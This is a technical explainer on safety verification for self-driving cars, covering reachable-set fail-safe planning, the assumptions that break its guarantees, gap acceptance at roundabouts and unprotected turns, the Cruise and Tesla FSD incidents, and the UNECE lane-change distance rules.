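RSS needs a separate formula for each kind of encounter. Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and his colleagues use a more general method, which computes everywhere each road user could be. The result, called a reachable set, contains every state a vehicle can reach by a given time with any combination of steering, braking and acceleration available to it. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, showed in test drives that a car can check its plans against these sets while driving.

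The sets grow quickly. If a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, it will be between 11 and 16 metres further on after one second, a range of 5 metres. The range is 20 metres after two seconds and 40 after three. If the other drivers may also swerve freely, their sets soon cover the whole road and leave the self-driving car nowhere to go.

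Set-based prediction makes the sets smaller by assuming that others obey the law. For example, it assumes that an oncoming driver may brake or speed up but won't cross into the car's lane where that is illegal. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

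Even these smaller sets would rule out most trajectories if the whole plan had to stay clear of them. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore check only that the car always has a way out. Each planning cycle has four steps:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
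2. The software computes the sets of places that others could legally occupy.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still escape, and plans a fail-safe trajectory from there. This has to avoid all the sets and end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place.
4. If it succeeds, the car follows the proposal. If it fails, the car keeps to the last approved trajectory, including the fail-safe part at the end.

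Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian is standing at a crossing 40 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car can stop in 15.5 metres. It can therefore follow its plan for another 24.5 metres, or about 2.4 seconds, before it has to brake. If the pedestrian turns away in that time, the software approves a new plan and the passengers never notice the fallback. If not, the car stops at the crossing.

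The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and adopts a new plan only if it includes a fail-safe trajectory that has been checked, so the car's safety does not depend on how the planner produced the plan. Pek and Althoff tested this on a BMW with a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front. In another test, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. The car remained safe in all 127 experiments, though these involved fairly simple traffic.

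*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to driving decisions made by a large language model. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to account for how drivers interact, and the full sets of possible movements to keep the car safe.

### How often the fallback would take over

A fallback that keeps intervening would make the car useless, so Pek and Althoff also measured how often theirs would intervene. They recorded four drives by a human along 17 kilometres of city and country road near Munich, in afternoon commuter traffic. They then ran the software on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as a planner's proposals.

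On the drive with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks and approved 98.36% of them. The remaining 101 add up to roughly 20 seconds of the 23-minute drive. The researchers reviewed these by hand and judged 47 justified. In 26, the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. In 18, the software's estimate of its surroundings was too uncertain, and in 3 a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road.

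The other 54 were false alarms. The software caused 33 of them because it did not know the right-of-way rules. In one of these, it allowed for an oncoming car turning left across the BMW's path as the BMW turned right. Numerical problems in the solver caused another 14. The last 7 came from one vehicle that turned into a parking area outside the map, after which the software assumed that the vehicle could drive anywhere.

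The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed immediately. A driver close behind might have, but a recording cannot show this because the drivers in it do not react to the braking. Althoff says in TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that the group's safety module did not reduce driving performance in simulation.

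### How the guarantees can fail

The proofs are sound, but a car that relies on them can still crash if an assumption is wrong. The braking values are the easiest to get wrong. If the front car in the 30 metres per second example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 90 metres but has kept only 79. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the rear car cannot know the true value. Assuming a very high value would be safer, but in the extreme case the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, which means a gap of 135 metres in this example.

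The car's own braking is uncertain too. Koopman and colleagues list overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres, slopes, bends and patches of ice among the things that can reduce it. They describe a front car that brakes on a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. If both are travelling at 15 metres per second and the ice limits the rear car's braking to 2 metres per second squared, the rear car needs a gap of 58 metres instead of 26. If both cars were on the ice, 16 metres would be enough, because the front car would slide as well. The difference in braking between the two cars matters most, and it is hard to measure from behind.

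Koopman and colleagues calculate safe gaps between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, ranging from 1.4 to 727 metres depending on the braking values assumed. A car that always allowed for the worst case would stay more than half a kilometre back, even on a dry summer road.

Perception errors also reduce the safety margin. If the software estimates the speed of the car in front at 30 metres per second when it is really 28, the calculated minimum gap is 7 metres too short. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, so the planner needs separate assumptions about people hidden behind other objects.

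Other road users may also break the rules. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on the common sense of others, but their own guarantee relies on others obeying the law. Their software can allow for someone who is already breaking a rule, but not for a driver who is about to break one. It also has to assume physical limits on how others move. In the BMW tests, it assumed that the pedestrian could move at no more than 2 metres per second, which is slower than a running child. Pek and Althoff point out that after a collision it would be possible to prove that the other party had broken the law, which may settle who pays but does not prevent the collision.

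Two self-driving cars can each pass a safety test and still be unsafe together. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) considers a scheme in which a regulator publishes a reference car and each developer tests its own model against it. Suppose all cars travel at 20 metres per second with 20-metre gaps and respond in half a second. The reference car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, model A at 8 and model B at 5. If A brakes to a stop in front of the reference car, the reference car stops with 1.7 metres to spare. If the reference car brakes to a stop in front of B, B stops with 3.3 metres to spare. Both models therefore pass. But if A brakes to a stop in front of B, B needs 5 metres more than it has and hits A.

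Li and colleagues derive a stricter remedy, in which a new car should brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference car and should generally stop in no more distance than the slowest-stopping one. Models A and B would both fail. Limiting hard braking has a drawback, though, since a car sometimes needs all its braking power to avoid a pedestrian.

### Caution and traffic flow

Wider margins make most of these failures less likely, but they take up road space. At 30 metres per second, a lane of 5-metre cars can carry about 1,280 cars an hour with 79-metre gaps and about 1,660 with two-second gaps. Other drivers are also more likely to move into long gaps.

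*ScenePilot* (2026) notes that the RSS distance can be longer than a car needs to avoid a collision, because it allows for a slow response and weak braking at the same time. Set-based methods can also be overcautious, because a gentle fail-safe stop takes longer, so the software has to predict further ahead and the sets grow. Braking from 15 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds at 2 metres per second squared, but 3.75 seconds at 4. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, chose 4 metres per second squared as a compromise. Passengers get a rougher stop on the rare occasions when the car uses its fallback, but fewer interruptions on ordinary trips.

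### Who sets the values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who proposed RSS, do not regard the need to choose parameter values as a flaw. Human drivers also make assumptions about what others will do, and courts decide after a crash whether those were reasonable. The researchers want regulators to set the values in advance, with different ones for wet or icy roads and for cars that respond faster than people. This would at least make the assumptions public, unlike those hidden in a learned planner.

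So far, the standards leave most of that work undone. IEEE 2846, which the engineering body IEEE published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about how other road users move that a safety model has to consider. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. Li and colleagues add that it does not specify how the car itself should behave or how to test it, and does not guarantee that two compliant cars will be safe together.

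Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, which they call micro-ODDs, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at about 55 miles per hour or a steep hill with ice. Each has its own limits on braking and grip, so engineers can prove that a reasonable gap is safe there. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right micro-ODD. The car can err on the side of caution, for instance by switching to the limits for ice before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded and co-authored the work.

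Recent work tries to set the values automatically. *SafeCast* (2025), a prediction model, estimates acceleration and braking limits from recorded traffic instead of using fixed ones, partly to reduce excessive caution. But the recordings contain mostly ordinary braking, while the guarantee depends on rare emergency stops. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which values based on average human driving could be too lax for bad weather and too strict for good weather.

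Their own system instead uses a vision-language model to classify the road surface and visibility from a camera image every two seconds, and adjusts the safety envelope to match. They tested it in a simulator with a vehicle ahead that braked hard to a stop. On snow, a car with fixed dry-road values succeeded in half of its runs, while the adaptive car succeeded in all 18.

However, the fixed car rarely failed by getting too close. It mostly slid out of its lane, because braking and steering share the same grip and the car tried to use more than the snow provided. The result therefore supports adjusting to grip in general more than it supports any particular following distance. The vision-language model's task was also easy because it had trained on images from the same simulator, where it got every label right in 98.3% of test images. On a real road, if it mistook snow for a wet surface,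 the car would plan for twice the grip it had.

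## Junctions and roundabouts

On an ordinary stretch of road, a car can stay safe mostly by keeping its distance. At a junction, it often has to cross or join a stream of traffic that has priority. The planner must decide whether the gap between two vehicles in that stream is long enough, which traffic engineers call gap acceptance.

### Gaps and critical gaps

A gap is the time between one vehicle passing a point and the next one reaching it. The critical gap is the shortest gap a driver will accept. Nobody can observe it directly, because a driver who rejects a gap of 3 seconds and accepts one of 6 shows only that the critical gap is between the two. Engineers of a self-driving car either set the critical gap themselves or let it follow from the planner's cost function.

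For example, a self-driving car waiting at the give-way line of a single-lane roundabout might need to travel 12 metres to clear the conflict zone, the patch of road where its path meets that of the circulating traffic. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it takes √(2 × 12 ÷ 2), or about 3.5 seconds. A circulating car 24 metres from the zone, travelling at 8 metres per second, will arrive in 3 seconds. By then the entering car will have covered only 9 of its 12 metres, so the planner rejects the gap. With a safety margin of one second, the critical gap is 4.5 seconds, and the circulating car would have to be at least 36 metres away.

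A larger margin costs more waiting than one might expect. If cars pass at random moments at an average rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of at least T seconds is (e^(qT) − 1 − qT) ÷ q. The exponential term dominates as T grows:

| Critical gap | Average wait, 900 cars an hour | Average wait, 1,350 cars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 s | 3.8 s | 7.2 s |
| 6 s | 7.9 s | 16.6 s |
| 8 s | 17.6 s | 42.9 s |

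Classic gap-acceptance models cover only the decision to accept or reject a gap, not how the vehicles then move, as Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem (2025) point out in *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions*. Many traffic models of this family also rule out collisions by construction, so they are of little use for studying safety.

### When the other car may leave first

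If there is an exit 12 metres ahead of the circulating car and its driver takes it, the conflict zone stays empty and the self-driving car could have gone at once. Whether the self-driving car should go or wait depends on the probability p that the driver will leave and on the consequences of being wrong.

A driver who stays in the circle can still avoid a crash. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes gently, at 1.2 metres per second squared, the zone will be clear just in time, and the driver will be annoyed at most. But a driver looking at a phone may not brake at all.

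Suppose the penalty is 4 points for waiting for the next gap, 20 for making someone brake and 10,000 for a collision. Entering is better than waiting when the probability of being wrong, 1 − p, times the penalty for being wrong is less than 4.

| If the driver stays in the circle | Cost of being wrong | Enter if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Always brakes | 20 | 80% |
| Brakes 99 times in 100 | about 120 | 96.7% |
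| Never brakes | 10,000 | 99.96% |

A planner that assigns a 90% probability to the other car exiting should therefore enter under the first assumption and wait under the other two. Better prediction of exits helps, but the right decision depends just as much on what the planner assumes about the other driver's attention.

### What makes roundabouts hard

The main unknown at a roundabout is which exit each vehicle will take. In *ROSA*, Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using drone recordings of a real roundabout from the public dataset openDD. Their model predicted where each road user would be five seconds later. Its average error was 2.99 metres when it had everyone's position, speed and acceleration, and 2.36 metres when it also had each vehicle's exit. The researchers knew the exits from the recordings, but a real car would have that information only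 if other vehicles transmitted their routes.

The curve of a roundabout also makes it harder to predict where other cars will go. A car travelling at 8 metres per second around a circle with a radius of 20 metres turns through 46 degrees in two seconds. Software that extended the car's current direction in a straight line would place it about 6 metres from its true position, towards the outside of the circle, as if it were leaving. Drivers' intentions are also harder to read, because both those staying in the circle and those about to leave are steering.

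In two-lane roundabouts, drivers also weave between lanes. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025), a survey, describes a car taking the second of three exits. It can stay in the outer lane, which is generally safer, or move to the inner lane and back. If the lanes have radii of 20 and 16 metres, the inner lane is about 13 metres shorter over half a circle, but using it means changing lanes twice among vehicles coming up from behind. In the survey's example, a car taking the third exit has to use the inner lane and then find a way out of it.

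Signalling and priority rules also differ by country. Britain's Highway Code asks drivers taking the first exit to signal left as they approach, whereas Germany's traffic code forbids signalling on entry. A car that enters without signalling is therefore probably not taking the first exit in Britain, but could be taking any exit in Germany. At the Place Charles de Gaulle in Paris, entering traffic has priority over circulating traffic, the reverse of the usual rule. However well a model learns signals from one country's recordings, it can still mispredict what drivers will do in another.

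### Results on recorded traffic and in simulation

A simple rule can handle many entries to junctions and roundabouts. In *Navigating roundabouts and unprotected turns in autonomous driving*, Gulzar, Muhammad and Muhammad added one to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The software first excludes vehicles on the car's own route and those whose paths cross that route before the give-way line. For each remaining vehicle, it compares when that vehicle and the car would reach the point where their paths meet. If the times differ by less than 11 seconds and the predicted positions are too close, the car yields.

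The researchers tested the rule in four stages, at a roundabout and at an unprotected left turn, where no signal holds back the oncoming traffic:

| Test | Roundabout successes | Left-turn successes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Real car, simulated traffic | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Real car, one human-driven car on a test site | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Recorded public traffic | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

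The rule stayed the same between the stages, but real sensors now had to find the other vehicle. In one left turn that the researchers analysed, the perception software did not detect the approaching car until it was very close, and braking came only at the end. The paper's summary gives a success rate of 87% on real data, which matches the two roundabout rows (21 of 24). With the left turns included, the rate is 58%.

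The last row comes from an open-loop test. In the 12 roundabout recordings, the software also planned to brake unnecessarily four times. On a public road, each instance of braking could have surprised a driver behind.

*ROSA-RL* (Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues, 2026) used the openDD recordings to predict only whether anyone would be in the conflict zone, at one-second intervals up to five seconds ahead. Its model detected 94% of the occupied moments one second ahead but only 55% five seconds ahead, and at five seconds 37% of its warnings were false. Predicting every path and then checking the zone, as the earlier *ROSA* system did, gave a similar overall score at that range. Approaching drivers start to adjust their speed for a gap about five seconds ahead, so the forecasts are least accurate when they would prevent the most braking.

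They then used reinforcement learning to train a planner to choose an approach speed from these forecasts and the confidence level of each. They did this part only in simulation, using the recordings to determine when the zone was occupied. In 100 scenes where a car without advice had to stop, the planner cut the number of stops by 80%, compared with 60% for the earlier system. It avoided as many stops as a version with perfect knowledge of the future.

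But in another 100 scenes that required no stop, the planner made the trip 7.5% longer, while perfect knowledge added at most 0.5%. Only 15% of the recorded scenes required a stop, so the planner might well lose more time than it saves in everyday traffic. The study used fewer stops as a stand-in for safety and did not measure crashes.

Much of the other recent work uses no recorded traffic. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner with model predictive control and a filter that corrects unsafe commands. In simulation, this raised the average success rate by 6.25% over the best existing method and cut a measure of motion sickness by 66%. Perfect scores in simulation did not carry over to the left turn in Tartu, so these gains are weak evidence of how the method would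 perform on a real street.

### Planning around drivers who react

Many systems predict how other road users will move and then plan around that forecast as if it were fixed. This can make a car passive. If a circulating car passes every 4 seconds and the critical gap is 4.5 seconds, the planner will never find a long enough gap. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A human driver would edge forward until another driver slowed down, but the forecast doesn't account for that reaction.

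An interactive planner predicts how others will respond to each of its candidate trajectories and includes those responses when comparing them. For example, it can account for a driver who will probably brake if the car enters. This is dangerous if the planner is too confident that others will brake. In the cost table above, assuming that a driver always brakes, rather than 99 times in 100, lowers the required certainty from 96.7% to 80%. A planner that made this mistake would routinely cut in front of other drivers, most of whom would brake.

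A planner can limit the risk by delaying its commitment with a contingency plan, which has a shared beginning and a separate continuation for each likely future. For example, a car travelling at 6 metres per second, 15 metres from the give-way line, can stop in 6 metres by braking at 3 metres per second squared. It can therefore hold its speed for another 9 metres, or 1.5 seconds, and still stop at the line. If the circulating driver takes the exit in that time, the car continues into the roundabout; otherwise, it brakes.

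The fail-safe trajectories described earlier also preserve an escape option, but only for emergencies. A contingency planner considers both emergency and ordinary continuations and chooses an initial segment that works for all of them. A planner limited to a single trajectory would have to brake immediately or accept the risk of continuing.

#### Acting on a hidden intention

The formal version of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The planner cannot observe part of the situation, such as whether a driver intends to leave the roundabout. It therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each possibility, and updates it with every new observation. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, taking into account how later observations will change the belief.

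Suppose the belief that the circulating driver will leave starts at 50%. The driver slows slightly, which 80% of leaving drivers do at this point and 20% of the others. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, so the belief rises to 80%. Then an indicator comes on. If 70% of leaving drivers use one here and 5% of the others have one on by mistake, the odds increase 14-fold to 56:1, or 98.2%. (This treats the two clues as independent.)

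With a driver who brakes 99 times in 100, 98.2% passes the 96.7% threshold. But that threshold assumes that waiting always loses 4 points. The circulating car reaches the exit in 1.5 seconds, and the planner can then detect whether it leaves. If watching loses 1.5 points when the driver leaves and 4 when the driver stays, entering at once is worthwhile only when the probability of leaving is above 98.7%. At 98.2%, the best choice is therefore to watch a little longer.

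Gulzar and colleagues describe a roundabout planner by Bey and colleagues (2021) that keeps many weighted guesses about a circulating vehicle's state and plans over the futures that could follow from them. The drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies with each decision. If the self-driving car and one other driver each have three possible actions, five decisions in a row give 9⁵, or about 59,000, possible futures. Adding another driver raises this to 27⁵, or more than 14 million.

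Tree search explores only some of the possible sequences of moves. Monte Carlo tree search, the most common version, tries out sequences, keeps a running average of how well each first move turned out, and spends more time on the promising ones. Computing time still rises with traffic, enough that *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses it as one measure of a roundabout scene's difficulty.

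In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2025) save time by cutting off high-risk branches of the search early. They tested this only in simulation, on a two-lane roundabout, and counted how often one vehicle entered a spot too soon after another had left it. This happened in 1.0% of cases when all the cars were automated and 3.2% when half had simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers followed a standard traffic model with random variation, and were probably easier to plan around than real drivers.

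#### Treating the entry as a game

Game-theoretic planners go further and model the other driver as someone who is also choosing the best response. In this example, each cell gives the self-driving car's cost and then the circulating driver's:

| | Driver holds speed | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Car enters | 100, 100 | 0, 2 |
| Car waits | 4, 0 | 5, 3 |

The car can enter while the driver brakes, or the car can wait while the driver carries on. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The payoffs do not determine which outcome will occur, and if each side expects the other to give way, they crash.

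A Stackelberg game removes the ambiguity by letting one side move first. If the car leads, it enters, because the driver's best response is then to brake. If the driver leads, the car waits. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes this form as a natural fit for roundabouts, provided the car keeps updating its model of the others as vehicles come and go. At most roundabouts, traffic law gives the circulating driver priority, and therefore the lead, so a car that acts as the leader at the give-way line breaks the law.

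Lin and colleagues object that real drivers act irrationally, judge the same gap differently and delay leaving the roundabout. Game-theoretic models capture something that fixed forecasts miss, but a planner should hardly rely on another driver finding the best response within a second to avoid a collision.

### Unprotected turns

Turning left across oncoming traffic requires the same decision at higher speeds. A 4.5-second gap is 36 metres long at the roundabout's 8 metres per second, 63 metres at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), and 81 metres if the oncoming driver is speeding at 18 metres per second. The self-driving car has to detect the oncoming vehicle and measure its speed at that distance. This helps to explain why the rule from Tartu, which depended on the same perception software in both places, did so much worse on the left turn than at the roundabout.

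A mistake is also harder to correct in a left turn than in a roundabout. In a roundabout, the two cars end up travelling in roughly the same direction, so the one behind can restore the gap by braking a little. In a left turn, the car's side is exposed to the oncoming vehicle, and stopping halfway may be the worst choice because it leaves the car in that vehicle's lane.

*Event-Driven Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed-Traffic Roundabouts* (Leyer and Heizmann, 2025) describes a planner that uses "last stopping points", the last positions where a car can stand without blocking another stream of traffic. Stopping beyond such a point no longer counts as cautious. The idea applies equally to left turns, where the planner has to resolve any uncertainty before the car enters the oncoming lane.

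### Road users hidden from view

All these calculations assume that the car can see the traffic. Leyer and Heizmann simulate single-lane roundabouts where buildings, plants or parked vehicles block the view. Their planner assumes that any hidden area contains a vehicle with priority until the sensors show otherwise, but it makes no such assumption about vehicles that would have to give way to the car. The simulations produced no collisions, but they included no road users other than vehicles, which all kept to the centre of their lanes.

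In the earlier example, the self-driving car needs 3.5 seconds to clear the conflict zone, and a car travelling at 8 metres per second covers 28 metres in that time. If a hedge limits the view to 20 metres, a hidden car could arrive in 2.5 seconds, so the self-driving car cannot enter. It can usually creep forward to see further, as long as its front stays out of the circulating lane.

If the hedge still hides too much, a planner that always assumes the worst case will wait for ever. It can avoid this in a few ways, each with a drawback. Accelerating at 3 metres per second squared instead of 2 cuts the time to 2.8 seconds and the necessary view to 23 metres, but is less comfortable. Assuming that hidden cars travel at no more than 7 metres per second helps about as much, but the assumption fails if one is going faster. The planner can also rely on the hidden driver to brake on seeing the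 car, as people do every day at blind junctions.

Moving obstacles create the same difficulty in left turns. A lorry opposite, waiting to make its own left turn, can hide the lane beside it. The software should also keep track of what the sensors detected earlier. A motorcycle that disappeared behind the lorry one second ago is still there, so it is an elementary mistake to treat the lane as empty because the sensors no longer detect anything.

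### Cruise's left turn in San Francisco

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, began an unprotected left turn at a green light in San Francisco. A Toyota Prius was approaching from the opposite direction in a lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's crash report to the state, the Prius was travelling at about 40 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone. The Cruise car's software predicted that the Prius would turn right into the street the Cruise car was entering, so it braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The Prius went straight and hit the side of the stationary car. People in both vehicles were injured.

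Predicting that the Prius would turn was reasonable, given its lane, but it also made the available time look longer. If the Prius had been 60 metres away, it would have arrived in 3.4 seconds at a steady 40 miles per hour, but in more than 5 if it had slowed to a walking or jogging pace for the turn. Stopping protected the car only if the prediction was right. A contingency planner would have searched for a move that was safe whether or not the Prius turned, but there may not have been one once the car was in the oncoming lane. Waiting at the start of the turn would have been safe in both cases.

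Cruise temporarily stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and updated the software in early July. In September it filed a recall with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covering the software in 80 vehicles. The filing said that the old version could mispredict another vehicle's path or react too little when that path suddenly changed. Cruise said the crash would not happen again with the update. That claim applies only to the circumstances of that crash, and the updated software might still fail with a cyclist, or with a driver who turns from the straight-on lane.

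The Prius driver was speeding and ignored the lane markings, so a safety envelope that assumes lawful behaviour would not have covered this crash.

### Tesla, red lights and opposing lanes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a level 2 system, so a human has to supervise it. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the software breaks traffic laws in ways that leave the driver too little time to step in. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles and lists 58 reported incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths.

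The reports mostly describe cars entering a junction against a red light or heading the wrong way. Six of the red-light cases ended in a crash with other vehicles, and four of those six caused injuries. In the wrong-way cases, the car moves into an opposing lane, for instance during or after a turn, or tries to enter a road the wrong way despite the signs. Other reports describe cars going straight on from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight.

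In at least some of the red-light cases, the car had first come to a complete stop. Supervision works badly here, because a driver stopped at a red light has little reason to expect the car to set off. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to notice and brake, it will have moved more than 6 metres and be travelling at 18 km/h. With firm braking, it stops about 8 metres from where it started, quite possibly in the path of crossing traffic.

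A full stop also suggests that the software had detected the red light, which would make the fault one of planning. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article republished from a consultancy, reports that investigators drew that conclusion. NHTSA's opening document does not draw it, and also mentions complaints that the car failed to detect the signal correctly or displayed the wrong colour, which would be a perception failure. The software might equally have responded to a green light meant for another lane.

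NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that December, requests a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including how the software classified the signal and what it planned to do. This could show whether the planning failed, because the software classified the signal as red but still planned to drive on, or whether the fault came before planning, because it classified the signal as green. NHTSA also asks whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then it had received 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports and 4 media reports, and had included violations at railway crossings in its definition of the alleged defect.

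Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address it there. Repeatable failures are easier to fix than random ones, but fixing the problem at one junction does not show how many others have the same layout.

In early September 2026, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina. NHTSA can close it, upgrade it to an engineering analysis or seek a recall. A separate NHTSA investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, has reached the engineering analysis stage, and news reports sometimes mix up the two.

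Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports a later crash at a junction in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. Lambert does not specify in the headline whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system. The crash would fall within the October 2025 investigation only if the system was FSD.

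## Lane changes, merging and overtaking

A car changing lanes at 100 km/h has no line where it can wait for a suitable gap, as it would at a roundabout, and the vehicle that matters most is often behind it. The difficulty of the decision depends on what happens if no gap appears. When changing lanes among traffic going the same way, the car can stay in its lane and lose a little time. In a forced merge, its lane ends, so it must find a gap or stop. When overtaking on a two-way road, it can wait as long as necessary before pulling out, but must then return to its lane before an oncoming vehicle arrives.

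### The critical distance

UN vehicle regulations specify how much space a lane change needs. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes them. Japan and most of Europe apply them, but the United States does not.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), or R79, covers steering equipment, including systems that change lanes when the driver switches on the indicator. It sets a minimum distance to a faster vehicle coming up in the target lane:

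S = (vᵣ − v)t₁ + (vᵣ − v)² ÷ 2a + vt₂

Here vᵣ is the speed of the approaching vehicle and v the speed of the car changing lanes. The first term is how much the gap shrinks before the approaching driver brakes, which R79 assumes happens after t₁ = 0.4 seconds. The second is how much it shrinks while that driver brakes at a = 3 metres per second squared. The third is the gap that has to remain, equal to the distance the car changing lanes travels in t₂ = 1 second.

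Take a car at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) and a vehicle approaching at 180 km/h (50 metres per second), as can happen on a German motorway. The closing speed is 22.2 metres per second, so the distance is:

- 8.9 metres before the other driver brakes
- 82.3 metres while the other driver brakes
- 27.8 metres for the remaining gap

The total is 119 metres. The 0.4-second delay is less harsh than it looks, because under R79 it starts when the car's front tyre touches the lane marking, after the indicator has been on for at least three seconds.

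However, R79's 2018 text requires only 43 metres in this example, rather than 119, because it treats any vehicle faster than 130 km/h as if it were travelling at 130. If a car moved into the lane 43 metres ahead of a driver doing 180 km/h, the driver would have to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it.

Two newer regulations drop this cap for vehicles the sensors have detected. UNECE's Regulation 157 (R157), cited here with amendments up to 2023, covers level 3 driving on motorways. Regulation 171 (R171), whose 01 series appears in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), covers level 2 assistance.

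| | R79 | R157 | R171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of approaching vehicle | Actual, up to 130 km/h | Actual | Actual |
| Delay before it brakes | 0.4 s | 0.4 s after a full second's detection, otherwise 1.4 s | As R157, but also at least 1.4 s after sideways movement begins |
| Distance for 100 against 180 km/h | 43 m | 119 m or 141 m | 119 m or 141 m |

The original R171, on EUR-Lex, lacked the extra condition about sideways movement.

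### An empty lane as far as the sensors reach

A fast vehicle may be approaching from just beyond the range of the rear sensors, so R79 sets a minimum speed for lane changes. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a system that detects vehicles up to 55 metres behind, the shortest range R79 accepts, generally may not change lanes below about 85 km/h. If the car were going slower, a vehicle approaching at 130 km/h would need more than 55 metres to slow down safely.

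R157 instead assumes that a vehicle is always approaching from behind, at the edge of the detection range and travelling 30 km/h over the limit, up to 160 km/h. At 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 130, the car therefore needs to detect vehicles 81 metres behind it. On a road with no limit, a driver doing 180 km/h could be just beyond that distance and would have to brake at about 5.6 metres per second squared to keep the required gap. A later amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

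The formula also assumes that the car holds its speed. If it moves in and then slows for a queue at 1 metre per second squared, the approaching driver has to match a falling speed, and the distance grows from 119 metres to about 153. R157 and R171 both require the system to account for such slowing.

### Too cautious for heavy traffic?

A 2020 proposal to amend R79, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), would have let manufacturers use their own formula if they kept to the same safety principle. The stated reason was that the regulation's formula requires gaps that are not usually available in some traffic.

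The objection has some force. Even when no vehicle is approaching faster from behind, R157 requires a gap of one second to the vehicle behind. If the car also keeps one second to the vehicle ahead, it needs a gap of about 61 metres at 100 km/h, including its own length. In a lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour at that speed, the average gap between bumpers is 51 metres. Human drivers often move into such gaps and let the spacing recover afterwards, but an automated car that obeys the rule has to wait for a longer gap or for another driver to open one.

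Even when the braking would stay below the limit of 3 metres per second squared, both regulations require systems to avoid making anyone slow down for a lane change that is not urgent, such as one to pass a slower vehicle.

Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval of FSD, has the largest published set of results for lane changes, covering 513 million in North America. On motorways, FSD had 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla cautions that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and drivers may switch FSD on where driving is easier. The figures also cover the software and a supervising human together, so they do not measure how many bad lane changes the human stopped.

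Tesla also reports that in 2.5% of these lane changes, the car had warned the driver about inattention in the preceding seven seconds. That is nearly 13 million lane changes. Tesla uses the low percentage to support its request that such warnings not block a lane change.

### Giving up halfway

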